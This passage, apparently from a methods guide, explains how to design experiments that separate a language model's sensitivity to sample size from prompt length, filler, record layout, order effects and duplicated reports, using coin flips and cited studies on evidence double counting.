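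If filler is hidden from the model's attention but still counted when later tokens are numbered, its effect can't be attributed to length, because it leaves a huge gap in the position numbers, unlike anything in the model's training. Du and colleagues used this method, found that accuracy still fell, and took this as evidence that length alone is harmful. But when Liu tried it on the secret-code task at 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 46 points, while the same filler did not lower accuracy when the model could attend to it.

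The experimenter should also check whether padding changes the model's estimate, as irrelevant words did in the start-token example. If it does, a change in width is hard to interpret.

### Padding with another coin

Flips of a second, irrelevant coin are the best-matched filler because they use the same words in the same format. A 4-flip prompt could contain 4 flips of a red coin and 116 flips of a blue one, followed by a question about the red coin.

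The irrelevant coin should have a different proportion of heads from the relevant one, so that the experimenter can tell if the model combines them. Suppose the model's prior is Beta(3, 1), the relevant red coin shows 3 heads in 4 flips, and the prompt also includes 116 flips of an irrelevant blue coin. If the blue coin also lands heads 75% of the time, a model that combined the coins would keep its estimate at 0.75 but become as certain as if the prompt contained 120 red flips. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that prompt length increases certainty. If the blue coin lands heads only 25% of the time, combining the coins would lower the estimate to 0.28, which is easy to notice.

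Combining the coins can be reasonable. If both came from the same factory, the blue coin's flips would be some evidence about what biases to expect in the red one. The prompt should therefore state that the two biases are unrelated. It should also label every flip with its coin, because "Red: heads" and "Blue: heads" are easier to keep apart than two unlabelled lists. In Liu's experiment, adding a few similar statements about other things barely affected performance, but adding statements about the same thing with different values hurt it badly.

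### Longer wording, or only the totals

Another way to equalise length is to use more words for each flip in the prompts with fewer flips. "Heads" could become "On the next toss, the coin spun in the air, came down on the table and landed heads." This needs no separate filler, and the flips stay evenly spaced within each prompt. But it works only when the numbers of flips aren't too far apart. If 120 flips take 240 tokens, 12 flips would need only 20 tokens each, but four would need 60 each, and a paragraph about a single toss may make it seem more important.

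The number of entries still grows with n, and that alone can affect a model's answers. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, found that splitting the same content into more records shifted models' answers by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging records that should have stayed separate shifted them 9 to 32 points in the opposite direction. The experimenter should therefore use the same layout, such as one flip per line, at every sample size.

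Giving the model totals instead of a list of flips avoids the problem. "3 heads in 4 flips" and "30 heads in 40 flips" are almost the same length, and without a list there is no middle position and no order to copy. But this is a different task, because a model might apply a textbook formula to the totals without being able to accumulate evidence from a list. Li and colleagues' results, in which stated totals made models' weights more erratic, show that a model can also handle a list better than totals. Totals are still useful as a comparison. If a model handles them well but not the list, its problem is probably with counting or remembering the flips. If it handles neither, it may not know what to do with a sample size.

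### Orders, endings and names

A model that gives more weight to recent flips makes very different predictions depending on whether a series ends in heads or tails. Averaging over random orders reduces this effect, but it takes many orders, and there are only four ways to arrange 3 heads in 4 flips.

Matching the endings is more efficient. The experimenter can end every series with one of those four arrangements, use each equally often at every sample size, and shuffle the earlier flips. A difference in predictions between 4 flips and 40 then can't come from the last four flips. However, matching doesn't stop a model from relying on recent flips. A model that used only the last four would give the same prediction at every sample size, and an experimenter who looked only at the predictions might mistake this for a successful fixed estimate.

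Swapping the names of the outcomes separates the effect of the evidence from a preference for the word "heads", but it can undo the match between the model's prior mean and the proportion in the prompt. Suppose a model's prior is Beta(3, 1) in favour of heads. With 75% heads, its ideal estimate for heads stays at 0.75 however many flips there are. After a swap to 75% tails, its ideal estimate for tails rises from 0.50 at 4 flips to 0.73 at 120. The experimenter should measure the prior again for each set of names and keep only the sets whose prior mean matches the proportion.

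### Copies that should not count

A final control adds exact copies of reports, which make the prompt longer without increasing the sample size. These copies will change the answers of a model that counts mentions but should not change those of a model that tracks evidence.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested this with news reports about invented people. They showed four models one report, several identical reports from different outlets, or three identical reports mixed with seven unrelated ones, then asked whether each claim was true. The mixture was the same length as ten copies. The table shows how often the models accepted the 80 false claims.

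| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 3 copies and 7 unrelated reports | 10 copies | 3 copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 40% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 93% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 99% | 85% | 0% |

Copies strongly influenced the two smaller models, and the note about a shared source hardly reduced their influence. Llama accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. In the length-matched condition, seven unrelated reports reduced its acceptance just as much, so the likelier cause is the longer prompt or the clutter in it rather than the repetition. Extra copies also lowered phi4's acceptance, though unrelated reports made no difference. Some of phi4's answers to the longer prompts ran past the length limit, which may account for part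 of that drop.

Changing the wording of a copy can make it more persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim when three reports expressed it in different words. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answer. With one or two documents, models changed their answer only when each document contained different evidence. With more documents, paraphrases of the same evidence changed the answer more often. One Gemini 2.5 model changed its answer 75.6% of the time when given paraphrases and 63.7% when given distinct evidence.

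These studies show that repetition has an effect, but not how large that effect should be, since different articles about an event can share some information without being copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, solved this by creating reports for which the correct response could be calculated exactly. Two sources each produced three reports about a hidden fact, either 0 or 1. Every report had a 65% chance of being correct, but the researchers varied the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source. The prompt gave all the relevant probabilities and stated which reports shared a source.

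At a correlation of 0, three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports. At a correlation of 1, they are worth only one. The amount of evidence therefore changes while the number of reports stays at six. The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to three agreeing reports:

| Correlation between reports from one source | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
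| Correct weight, in independent reports | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.91 | 2.64 | 2.18 | 2.91 |

Haiku gave too much weight to agreement at every level, and it treated three reports that carried the same information almost as if they were independent. Two open models did worse on those reports, with weights of 3.4 for Qwen2.5-32B and 5.5 for Gemma 3 27B. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were nearly perfect. GPT-6 Luna instead gave agreeing reports too little weight, often just repeating the starting probability from the prompt.

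In a separate test, Shao and colleagues replaced one report with either a new report from the same source, an exact copy, or a paraphrase. Opus and Sol changed their answers by exactly the right amount for a new report, and gave nearly the same answers for a copy as for a paraphrase. Haiku changed its answers 1.2 to 2.8 times as much as it should have for a new report.

Shao and colleagues tried to fix overcounting by telling models to count each source only once, but this made the models' estimates worse when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, so they discarded good evidence and ended up much further from the correct probability. Haiku also got worse at a correlation of 0, but it improved at a correlation of 1. A milder note, which explained that copies add no evidence but that different reports from one source can, did almost no harm. A coin prompt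 should likewise explain which reports are copies without telling the model how to count.

The near-perfect results don't show that Opus and Sol can judge independence for themselves, because the prompt supplied every probability they needed and both models could reason before answering. When the researchers replaced some of those numbers with verbal descriptions, Opus matched the exact answer in only 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Both had matched it in all 998 before. Some of these misses were unavoidable because the exact answer depended on numbers that were no longer in the prompt.

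For coins, the corresponding test compares 4 flips, each reported by ten people, with 40 flips, each reported by one person. Both prompts have 40 lines, 30 of which report heads. Each line gives the flip's number and the observer's name, so the prompt shows which reports describe the same flip. The prompts have the same length and proportion of heads, and only the sample size differs.

### A worked protocol

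One experiment can combine these controls. It should use a model that provides next-token probabilities and a prompt stating that the coin's bias is fixed and the tosses are independent.

1. **Measure the prior.** The experimenter asks for the probability of heads before any flips, using perhaps 20 wordings and several pairs of outcome names. Four flips allow a mixed proportion of only 25%, 50% or 75%, so the experimenter keeps the versions in which one outcome has a prior probability close to 0.75.
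2. **Fix the proportion.** That outcome makes up 75% of the flips at every sample size. This is the mean-matched proportion, so the ideal estimate stays at 0.75.
3. **Cross sample size with length.** Series of 4, 12, 40 and 120 flips each appear in prompts of 500 and 2,000 tokens, with neutral filler before the first flip. Some of the shorter series also appear with filler between the flips or with flips of another coin, to check for effects of distance and format.
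4. **Randomise the order.** Every series ends with one of the four arrangements of 3 heads and 1 tails. The experimenter shuffles the rest and uses the same endings equally often at each sample size.
5. **Measure how far new evidence moves the estimate.** Eight new flips follow under a separate heading. In one version, six are heads, and in the other, two are heads. The difference between the two next-flip probabilities is the swing.
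6. **Measure the spread of sample paths.** In a separate run without the new flips, the model generates many paths of 20 flips. The length stays at 20 for every sample size, so a model that ignored n would show no narrowing.
7. **Test copies.** The experimenter repeats the swing measurement with 4 flips reported ten times each and with 40 flips reported once each.

The swing has an advantage over adding a single tails. Both versions add exactly eight flips, so any effect of the extra length cancels out. Eight flips also produce a larger change, which makes rounding errors less important. For a reasoner with a Beta(a, b) prior:

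```
swing = (6 - 2) / (a + b + n + 8)
```

The prior mean doesn't appear in this formula, but the prior's weight does. To estimate it, the experimenter can measure the swing with no earlier flips. If the model updates correctly from a Beta(3, 1) prior, that swing will be 4/12, or 0.33. The ideal results for this prior are:

| Flips | 4 | 12 | 40 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.144 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 0.039 |
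| Swing | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.077 | 0.030 |
| Standard deviation of estimates from 20-flip paths | 0.171 | 0.141 | 0.115 | 0.104 |

In the test of copies, the ideal swing is 0.250 for 4 flips reported ten times and 0.077 for 40 separate flips. A model that counted every line as a separate flip would give 0.077 for both.

The experimenter can then estimate the effects of sample size and length with a regression:

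```
ln(swing) = c + β × ln(n) + λ × ln(total tokens)
```

β is the effect of sample size, and λ is the effect of length. In ordinary coin prompts, the number of tokens rises almost in step with n, so the regression could not tell the two apart. Here each sample size appears at both lengths, which makes them independent of each other. The ideal values are −0.62 for β and 0 for λ.

β is not −1, although the swing shrinks in proportion to 1/n in large samples, because the prior and the eight new flips make up much of the total when n is small. For a reasoner who discounts flips by a factor of 0.9, β would be only about −0.05. The regression assumes a straight line on a log-log plot, so the experimenter should also look at the four sample sizes separately. A model whose certainty levels off after 12 flips can have the same β as one whose certainty rises slowly throughout.

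### What each account predicts

Five accounts of the model's behaviour make different predictions about this experiment:

- **Bayesian updating:** the model gives every flip full weight, starting from a Beta(3, 1) prior.
- **Discounted updating:** the model does the same but multiplies the weight of earlier flips by 0.9 at each new flip.
- **Proportion only:** the model reduces the old series to its share of heads and gives that share a fixed weight against the new flips.
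- **Length:** the weight of the old series depends on the number of tokens in the prompt.
- **Copying:** the model looks for earlier appearances of the last three flips and predicts whatever followed them.

The proportion-only account works only if the weight is fixed. If a model instead recalculated the share of heads over all the flips, old and new, its estimate would move less after a long series because it would be dividing by a larger total. Its estimates would then be close to those of a Bayesian with a very weak prior.

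The experiment needs two further comparisons, both using series of 40 flips. For the late-tails comparison, the experimenter takes a series that starts with three tails and ends with three heads, and swaps them so that the tails come last. For the earlier-matches comparison, the experimenter picks shuffled series with the same number of heads and the same last three flips. When those three flips appear earlier in a series, the next flip is usually heads in some of the series and usually tails in the others.

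| Account | More flips: swing from 4 to 120 flips at the same length | Padding: swing as filler increases | Late tails: change in the probability of heads | Earlier matches: change in the probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | Falls from 0.25 to 0.03 | No change | No change | No change |
| Discounted updating | Falls from 0.34 to 0.28, then levels off | No change | Falls by 0.27 | Little change |
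| Proportion only | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Length | No change | Falls | No change | No change |
| Copying | Falls, but varies widely between orders | No change | Rises or falls, depending on the series | Follows the earlier matches |

If a model is copying, the swing falls as the old series gets longer, because the old series then contains more of the matches and the eight new flips have less influence. An experimenter who relied only on the first comparison could mistake copying for Bayesian updating. The next table gives the clearest comparison for each pair of accounts.

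| | Discounted updating | Proportion only | Length | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bayesian updating** | Late tails | More flips | More flips | Earlier matches |
| **Discounted updating** | | Late tails | Late tails | Earlier matches |
| **Proportion only** | | | Padding | Earlier matches |
| **Length** | | | | Earlier matches |

A real model may combine several of these behaviours. For example, it could count flips with some discounting and also become slightly more certain in longer prompts, which would make both β and λ negative. The size of each effect then matters more than which account fits best.

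Adding filler between the flips can also show whether a model discounts old flips by the number of later flips or by distance in tokens. If it discounts by the number of later flips, the filler should make no difference. If it discounts by distance, as relative position signals might cause it to, old flips should fade faster when they are spread out. For example, if a model's discount factor is 0.9 per flip when each flip takes two tokens, the total weight of its evidence can't exceed that of ten undiscounted flips. With eight tokens per flip, that limit would drop to about three, and the model would become less certain even though the prompt contained the same flips.
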